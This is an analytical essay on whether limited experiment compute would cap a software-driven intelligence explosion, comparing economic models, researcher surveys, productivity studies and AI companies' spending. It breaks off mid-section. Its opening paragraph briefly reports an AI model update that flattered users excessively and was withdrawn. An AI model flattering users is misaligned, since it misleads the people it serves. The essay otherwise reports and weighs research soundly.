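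Feedback from users arrives only as fast as people react. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. With hundreds of millions of users, a company can discover a problem like this within days. But finding out whether an AI tutor's pupils still remember their algebra after a year takes a year, however many pupils there are. AI systems can simulate pupils, but somebody has to follow real ones to check how accurate the simulation is.

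AI research depends much less on robot data. A computer can check whether a program runs and whether a new model scores higher than the last, so an AI could become much better at AI research without robots. High scores don't guarantee that a model will be useful to people, but a software explosion could progress far before that mattered. Robot data matters far more to the chip production loop, in which machines would have to do the work of builders and technicians.

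### The software route has the shortest waits

An AI trying to improve quickly would therefore probably start with software, although Loosemore and Goertzel expected it to start with hardware. The software loop has no long physical waits. Its main delay is a training run of several months, which companies have good reasons and several ways to shorten. Each round of the chip technology loop includes about six months of manufacture in existing factories, much of it spent in queues, and a new production process takes longer. The chip production loop is the slowest, because new factories take years to build. A company that relied on software alone could avoid the waits for chips and factories, but it would have to divide the chips it already had among training runs, experiments and the AI researchers.

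## Economic models of how far more thinking can replace experiments

A company that relied on software alone would still have to test its ideas, which in AI research usually means training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. This kind of research hardly depends on Kelly's cells and particle colliders, so the dispute about a software intelligence explosion is now about chips.

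Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. Research labour could therefore grow about a thousandfold while the compute available for experiments stayed the same, or shrank because AI researchers also run on chips. How much this would speed up research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

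### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists often describe production with a formula in which this elasticity is the same however plentiful either input becomes:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In a factory, Y is output, K is machinery and L is labour. For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether from people or AI. The weight α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. ρ (rho) sets how well the inputs can replace each other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

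If K and L both stand at 1 today, Y is also 1. Now keep K at 1 and let labour grow. When ρ is −1, L^ρ is the same as 1/L, so a thousandfold increase in labour shrinks it to 0.001. For any negative ρ the labour term shrinks towards zero in this way, and only the compute term remains:

maximum speed-up = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −1, this is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could only double the pace. The table gives the speed-up for other values, with fixed compute and equal weights.

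| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The top row matches Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting. In the bottom row, ρ approaches zero and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas formula. With equal weights, this is the square-root rule from the balanced-budget example, and it has no upper limit.

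In the lower four rows, a tenfold increase in labour gives similar results, but a millionfold increase gives results from 6 to 1,000. People with nearly the same view of how research works today can therefore expect very different things from an intelligence explosion.

### Science as a whole

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply the Cobb–Douglas version to all of science and technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they write

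research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is cognitive labour and P stands for physical labour and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the United States, where labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. If cognitive labour rises a hundredfold and physical inputs stay the same, research effort rises by 100^0.7, or about 25 times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then raise research effort to the power 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The twenty-five-fold increase in effort then makes technological progress about 11 times faster at first. For progress to be ten times faster, cognitive labour would have to grow 80-fold, compared with 22-fold if equipment and physical work didn't matter. So in this model, the need for equipment and physical work raises the cognitive labour required by a factor of less than four.

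That is a small obstacle compared with the growth they expect. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. Even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, they conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in ten years is likely.

The weak point is the assumption that the elasticity is 1. Labour's share of spending gives the exponent if the Cobb–Douglas formula is right, but it doesn't show that the formula is right, because a laboratory could spend 70% of its budget on staff at any elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.7 and the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 17-fold. With the allowance for duplication, progress would be about eight times faster, slightly less than the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century of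 progress into a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic possibility, in which researchers first do the work they can divide up, until almost nothing is left except waiting for experiments that must run one after another. In their formula for this, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that their case is no longer clear under this assumption.

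They also point out that the slowest fields don't determine the average pace of progress. Mathematics and computer science could advance by centuries while particle physics made no progress. That is a fair point about technology in general, but it is little help to a company that works only on AI.

### Epoch AI's case for an early stop

Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to AI research in 2025 and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* builds on earlier work in which Epoch AI's researchers found a software explosion about as likely as not if research effort was the only input. The essay adds experiments as a second input, which effort can only partly replace. For the elasticity of substitution between the two, it uses 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.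 With that figure, according to Epoch AI, an explosion would end before software had improved tenfold.

An elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of −0.43 and a maximum speed-up of about 5. But this limits speed, while Epoch AI's claim is about the total improvement, which the essay doesn't derive. The missing step is probably the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour spent on it doubles. Once AI does the research, better software provides more labour. If the return is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough labour to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates, whereas below 1 it slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that at these returns, with no other bottleneck, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

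That return falls as research labour grows if the stock of chips stays fixed. With equal weights, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.5% today. If the elasticity is 0.7, another 1% adds only 0.27% once labour has grown tenfold. The return falls in the same proportion, so a return of 1.9 drops to about 1.0 and the acceleration ends. The next table shows how far software would improve before that point if research labour grew in step with software and nothing else changed the return.

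| Elasticity | Return of 1.2 at the start | Return of 1.9 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 0.83 | 5.4 times | about 170 times |
| 0.91 | 29 times | about 30,000 times |
| 1 | never ends | never ends |

The top row agrees well with Epoch AI's "less than an order of magnitude". So the claim follows from the manufacturing figure, and whether it holds depends almost entirely on whether that figure applies to AI research.

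Epoch AI also points out that, of the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but AI has also attracted a lot of money and talent, which could have caused both trends. Epoch AI adds that decades of better programming tools have not led to explosive scientific progress. But Amdahl's law would predict that even if chips were unlimited, because programming is only one part of research.

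Epoch AI calls the evidence low in quality, says there is no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and doesn't rule out a value of 1 or more. It concludes that people should treat a software explosion as unlikely by default.

### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100, but he thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

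One reason is that the estimates come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital. In the data, that ratio typically varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. It is hard to tell one elasticity from another using changes that small, just as two different formulas both fitted Waldinger's result. This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but not to prefer a higher number, because the real elasticity could just as well fall once labour became a thousand times more plentiful.

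Davidson also argues that factory data measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The formula treats a brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, so brilliance can never lift progress above the ceiling. In reality, researchers with good judgement learn more from the same compute. If better-designed tests gave the same information for a tenth of the compute, the company would in effect have ten times the chips, and the ceiling would rise from 6 to nearly 60. But there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from one test. A sceptic can accept a large gain from better experiments and still expect progress to slow down afterwards, because the remaining ideas take more and more tests to find.

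Factories also have time to adapt. Estimates of the elasticity are higher over long periods than over a year or two, and the Cobb–Douglas formula, which has an elasticity of 1, describes long-run growth quite well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that extra workers are of limited use at first, because there are too few machines for them, but become more useful as businesses invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might find such methods in days or weeks. They might concentrate on improvements that need few large tests, such as better training data or better tools around a finished model. Davidson compares this to having several routes to the same place and needing only one to be open.

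This may be right, but those routes also have to allow enough progress, and new research methods need testing like any other idea. Davidson mentions an extreme case, credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which there are so many AIs that they can work through a neural network's calculations by thinking and need no experiment compute. But the AIs would run on chips, and would use far more of them than the experiment would. Davidson accepts that this is impractical, and offers it only to show that thinking can in principle completely replace experiment compute.

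The range of −0.2 to 0 comes mostly from Davidson's guess at the maximum speed-up, which the formula converts into an elasticity. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Unlimited labour could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones early, make every piece of software more efficient and think of much better ideas. The guess is reasonable, but Davidson acknowledges that it gives a sceptic who finds a maximum of 5 believable no reason to change their mind. AI companies' own records don't resolve the disagreement either, because the elasticity that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate from them in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depends on how they count experiments.

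### Cheaper tests and tests near full scale

Davidson's most interesting reply is that the relevant input may be the number of experiments, not the number of chips. When better algorithms halve the compute that a model of a given ability requires, a company can run twice as many tests of such models on the same chips. Software progress would then increase both thinking and experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace at any elasticity, so the ceiling disappears.

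A sceptic can answer that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that useful tests need. Companies have mostly used better algorithms to train more capable models, and they need to know whether an idea works at that level. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final runs, enough for 900 such tests. If its algorithms became ten times as efficient and it used the gain to train a better model, it could still run only 900.

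Researchers don't yet know whether small tests can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues say that experiments with little compute may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and might learn to do so better. They think the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they can't tell whether experiments have to. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson himself, so some people at AI companies share this uncertainty.

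Davidson replies that if tests near full scale were the bottleneck, as the sceptic argues, progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips in that time, so the world can now run fewer such tests than it could before, but progress did not slow.

This is evidence against such tests having controlled the pace so far, but it is weaker evidence about a future with a thousand times the labour. The number of AI researchers also grew quickly during those ten years, and they may have made up for the lost tests by choosing the remaining ones better. In the formula, one input can become somewhat scarcer without much effect as long as the other grows. The scarcer input limits progress once the other has grown so much that more of it no longer helps.

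### Bob, the abacus and the slow company

Greenblatt objects to the usual way of applying the formula, which sets today's labour and compute to 1 with equal weights and so assumes that the present mix is balanced. In a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker, someone could set that researcher's labour to 1, take a ρ of −0.4 from manufacturing, and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make AI progress only about six times faster. Real AI companies already outpace that lone researcher by far more than that. The same method would also understate the gains from more compute in a world with today's researchers and a single abacus.

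Davidson answers that we can observe whether the mix is lopsided. Companies pay very high salaries to attract the best researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable now. In Bob's world nobody would pay for another chip, because Bob couldn't use the existing ones. This is a fair defence of giving the two inputs roughly equal weights today, and as the balanced-budget example showed, a company can create such a balance by shifting its spending between them.

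But a low elasticity is harder to reconcile with history. Greenblatt estimates that experiment compute grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, while research labour grew between a thousand- and ten-thousandfold. If the two were balanced in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, compute would have become so abundant relative to labour that doubling it again would speed up research by only about 1%. Companies would then be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share is growing.

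Davidson found Greenblatt's argument persuasive against the simple version of the formula. The argument is much weaker if K stands for the number of tests near full scale, since that number has hardly grown. A company has to buy far more compute every year just to run as many of these tests as before. Greenblatt's argument therefore leaves the sceptics with the narrower claim that large tests are hard to replace, instead of a general claim about compute.

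In another thought experiment for that version, Greenblatt imagines a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company would make progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, a company whose staff thought ten times faster than people and were all as good as OpenAI's best should make progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. It would be odd if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

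The slowdown from cutting labour matches the speed-up from increasing it by the same factor only when the elasticity is 1. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster. So one can believe that the aliens would do badly and still expect modest gains from AI. Nobody has run the experiment, but a full tenfold slowdown would be harder to reconcile with modest gains, because it would mean that labour, not large tests, mainly limits research between the aliens' level and ours. Davidson considers this probably the best argument against the narrower claim, though not a conclusive one.

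### A model with tasks that AI cannot do

So far L has been a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a great one. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and no number of first-year computer science students would have done the same. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses this example to argue for a model with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a chip can do on those tasks.

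Tadepalli shows that an explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but research can go only as fast as people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

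Tadepalli compares growth rates to test whether the conditions hold. Based on a weighted average of several estimates, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for every doubling of research effort, and this figure must exceed 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. So capability seems to be improving quickly enough, but efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

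These inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

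The main limitation for the dispute about experiments is that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", as Tadepalli says. The model uses chips only to run AI researchers, not to test their ideas. Tadepalli's appendix suggests that counting experiment compute as part of the research effort would raise that effort's past growth from about 2.4-fold to 3.2-fold a year and lower the return on efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion. Some of the past gains that the model attributes to researchers would then have come from extra experiments, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep adding. The random draws include this case, but only at the edge of the range.

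The model also leaves out things that would favour an explosion. It assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research. An AI with better judgement than any human about which idea to test counts only as a more efficient version of an ordinary researcher.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity by estimating how much a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities increases the productivity of AI research, given the bottlenecks that exist at the time. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point added at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. This method reflects today's shortage of chips, but it can't predict how much worse the shortage would become as AI researchers multiplied. In a note for the evaluation organization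 METR (2026), two of them add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

In April 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 10% and 40%, taking compute bottlenecks into account. Davidson defined such an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, in under a year and without new hardware. Davidson thought that bottlenecks would probably matter little early on but could stop the process later. They may matter more in the early stage than that suggests, however. With a thousand times the labour, a ρ of −0.2 already limits the speed-up to 10 times, compared with 32 times at a ρ of 0.

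Four months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated how large an explosion might be. Its forecasts start when AI has fully automated AI research and don't cover whether that will happen. A year of progress means a year at the 2020–2024 pace, when better software and more compute together raised effective training compute about tenfold annually, but in the forecasts all the progress has to come from software.

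| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson's April threshold corresponds to about five years of progress in one year, so it lies between the two rows, and the two forecasts roughly agree.

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. In their Cobb–Douglas model, the faster thinking speeds up software progress 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. After considering several other methods, they settle on a lower median estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They assume a median return to research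 of 1.2, so progress is slightly more likely than not to accelerate after the initial jump, until software approaches its limits. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say nobody should trust the exact numbers.

The model sets the elasticity between labour and experiment compute at 1. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for fixed compute elsewhere, for example by lowering their estimate of the return from about 4 to about 3 at one step. But a lower elasticity would change the course of the explosion as well as its size. At a ρ of −0.2, within the range Davidson considers likely, 900 times the labour would make software progress about 10 times faster, close to their median. Each further 1% of labour would then add only 0.2% to the pace instead of 0.5%, and the return of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5, so progress would start fast and then slow. In their model, software provides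 half of normal progress, so software improving at eight times its usual rate means four times the usual overall pace. A year that began at that pace and then slowed would bring less than four years' worth of progress.

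## What AI researchers say limits them, and what their employers pay for

Loosemore and Goertzel had no such models in 2011 and relied partly on companies' complaints about a shortage of staff. AI researchers have since answered questions about what limits their work, and AI companies' financial accounts give an idea of what the companies are short of.

### From a shortage of people to a shortage of chips

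In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, most AI researchers would have agreed with Loosemore and Goertzel. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete responses, two-thirds from academics. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would hire people first and about a fifth said they would buy computing power first. In the previous two years, 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute.

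Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried more about running short of it and more often put it at the top of their budgets, according to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey. The leading AI companies use the most compute, so the average answer from 2022 is a poor guide to them.

By 2025, compute was the limit researchers mentioned most often. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Compute came up as a possible constraint on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. The interviewers did not ask anyone to rank compute against labour, so these counts reflect what came to mind. One scientist at a leading company instead called human time "a very key constraint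 on progress".

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. But ideas take up little of a researcher's day. The eight researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described planning as quick and coding and debugging as slow. An AI that took over only the coding would therefore save researchers a lot of time, but it would also produce more experiments to run on the same chips. An AI that could tell good ideas from bad would need fewer experiments.

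### Guesses about 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former staff of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast. The copies would run on their own chips, and the company's other compute would keep growing at its usual rate.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress as a whole |
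|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for 10 years' worth |

The five researchers disagreed about both the size and the direction of the change. Researcher 4 expected the gain to shrink as the work went on, as a sceptic would, but Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

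Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, put the typical answer at about a fivefold speed-up. With 900 times the labour, that implies a ρ of about −0.4 in the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, close to the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used. But Kokotajlo and Lifland double the answer for software alone, because the question was about AI progress as a whole, and roughly half of that comes from larger training runs, which extra thinking would not speed up. A tenfold speed-up implies a ρ of about −0.2, the lower end of the range that Davidson prefers in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, so the same five guesses can support either side depending on whether they are doubled.

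The answers are also inconsistent. The interviewers asked about particular gains, such as bug-free experiments, better designs and smaller tests. Multiplying the estimates for these gains typically gives a speed-up of 14, nearly three times the direct answer. The estimates for bug-free experiments alone ranged from 5% faster to five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the same inconsistency in their own forecast for AI that matches the best human researchers. Adding up the separate gains gave a speed-up of 417, while two methods based on surveys gave about 25. They discarded the 417 figure because it felt too high.

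### Better colleagues or more chips

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked a simpler question of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. How much faster would research go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one? The median answer was 6.25 times. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

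Both companies are hypothetical, since real ones employ a mixture of people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that today's staff are halfway between the two, so raising everyone to the level of the best would make research about 2.5 times faster (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25).

This is the most direct testimony for the 2011 view, because the imaginary company gets better researchers and no extra chips. It comes from eight people who know the forecasters socially, but they had worked with both median and excellent colleagues, whereas nobody has experience of 900-fold labour. A sceptic can still accept the answer, because a gain of 2.5 times is well below even the ceiling of about 5 that follows from the manufacturing figure.

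When the question is about extra chips, the answers vary even more.

| Who answered | Speed-up from ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| One researcher on Google's Gemini models | About 5 times |
| 185 people in a Twitter poll aimed at machine learning researchers | Between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the upper end |
| Six AI safety researchers | 1.2 times |

The first figure comes from Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, and the other two from informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite. The differences make sense if people who train large models depend on chips far more than people who study small ones. The Gemini researcher's work is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but the figure is one person's offhand guess.

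### What staff say AI does for them

AI companies also ask their staff about uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies their effective labour. At Anthropic, the median answer was about 2 for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fewer than 20 people answered each time. For its next major model, Mythos Preview, the company polled about 130 people and reported an uplift of 4.

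Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes three things a fourfold productivity gain could mean. In the strictest sense, AI would help Anthropic as much as if every employee could fit four hours of work into each hour. It could also mean that Anthropic would need four times as many employees without AI, which is a smaller gain because extra people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The essay gives a guess of about 1.55 for the true figure in the strictest sense, and says that a figure of 4 would be reason to expect fully automated AI research much sooner.

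The last meaning can be very misleading. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on one analysis. AI cuts that to 20 hours, but the next analysis has to wait for an experiment, so the researcher spends the other 20 hours building charts that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so the researcher looks 3.5 times faster. But if the charts are worth a fifth as much as the analysis, the week was only 1.2 times as valuable as before.

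METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. On one version of the question, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. In 2024, one of Owen's eight interviewees had called a productivity gain of 20–50% within five years extremely optimistic. If the survey is even roughly right, many people exceeded that gain within two years.

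### How far to trust these answers

There is good reason to think the survey's estimates are too high. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later that year. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. The true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where it would have helped them most. The first result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it is still the best evidence that people judge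 their own speed badly.

The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, a reported uplift of 4 would actually be 2.7, though nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same. METR's own employees, who know about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

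When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, it criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Still, staff estimates are almost the only public evidence about models that companies use internally before release. METR recommends also asking managers, who might judge the value of an employee's work more soberly than the employee does.

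### More money for chips than for people

Companies' spending is harder to exaggerate. Epoch AI compiled the figures below from press reports about Anthropic and from the documents that two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before selling shares in January 2026.

| Spending in 2025, millions of dollars | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (nine months) | Z.ai (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
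| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | at most 2,900 | 48 | 72 |

Anthropic's last figure includes all its other costs, such as rent, and all three companies' last figures include people who do no research. Each company still spent more on research compute than on all its staff, and the two Chinese companies spent two and a half to three times as much on research compute as on staff. Labour's share is therefore far below the 70% typical of American research and development as a whole.

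Only a minority of this compute goes into the final training runs of models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai over about a year ending in 2025, compared with the earlier figure of about 10% for OpenAI. The rest paid for experiments, but also for artificial training data and models that the companies never released, so the share for experiments alone is smaller than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from leaked figures of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, doubling the research figure on the assumption that OpenAI had spread that cost over two years.

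OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 only about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research, while the rest served users. OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research compute by turning its customers away. It kept serving them for the revenue, part of which it spends on next year's chips.

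Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a plan to have AI improve AI, and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. That is more than 80 times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. The commitments run over several years and include compute for customers, so they can't be compared directly with a year's salaries, but Anthropic would be unlikely to sign them if it expected clever AI researchers to make chips unimportant.

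### Why a few researchers earn so much

The pay of the best researchers seems to suggest the opposite. Typical pay at leading AI companies is around $1 million a year, and a few stars earn over $30 million, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI researchers packages worth $100 million. This looks like the talent shortage that Loosemore and Goertzel described.

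But part of the reason for such offers is that experiments are scarce. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time, and a star researcher learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help if they all learn from the same two experiments. With unlimited chips, the company could test everybody's ideas and would need the star's judgement less. At OpenAI's 2025 level of spending, somebody whose choices made research compute 1% more productive would have been worth $90 million a year.

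The example also shows why pay is a bad measure of ability. The star is 1.5 times as productive but may earn 30 times as much, since even a small advantage is valuable when a billion people use the product. Stars may also know the results of expensive experiments at a rival company, and many of them manage teams. Copying the best researcher a million times would therefore help less than the pay gap suggests.

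### From spending shares to a thousandfold change

If a company divides its budget sensibly, like the laboratory director in the earlier example, its spending shows roughly how much it values a little more of each input. Excluding final training runs, MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 30% on staff and 70% on research compute. If doubling both would double the pace of research, then 1% more staff adds about 0.3% to the pace and 1% more compute adds about 0.7%. These figures are rough. A company that can't find more good people at any price would value them at more than it pays, and Anthropic's staff share may be higher.

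As with the American figure, these shares are compatible with any elasticity of substitution. All four rows below fit a 30/70 split.

| Elasticity | 10% more staff | 1,000 times the staff, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.9% faster | 2.2 times faster |
| 0.83 | 2.9% faster | 3.6 times faster |
| 1 | 2.9% faster | 7.9 times faster |
| 1.25 | 2.9% faster | 24 times faster |

With Davidson's equal weights, the thousandfold increase in the second row would make research 10 times faster instead of 3.6 times. So AI companies' financial accounts are a reason to lower such forecasts somewhat, whatever the elasticity is. To estimate the elasticity, researchers need to see how companies changed their mix of staff and chips when prices changed, or test directly how much they can discover with less compute.

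## Statistical estimates and controlled tests in AI research

Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to AI researchers' pay. How companies responded is evidence about the elasticity of substitution. As chips got cheaper, a company that could easily use them in place of staff would buy far more computing power per employee, while one that needed the two in fixed proportions would hardly change its mix. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu used this idea to make a first estimate for leading AI companies and got two answers, each supporting a different side of the dispute.

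### The data and the equation

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each observation needs four numbers, and companies publish few of them.

Employee counts come from PitchBook, a business data provider that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for some years, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and websites where people report their pay. For the price of compute, Whitfill and Wu used the rental price of the chips each company probably had, adjusted for how many calculations those chips could do.

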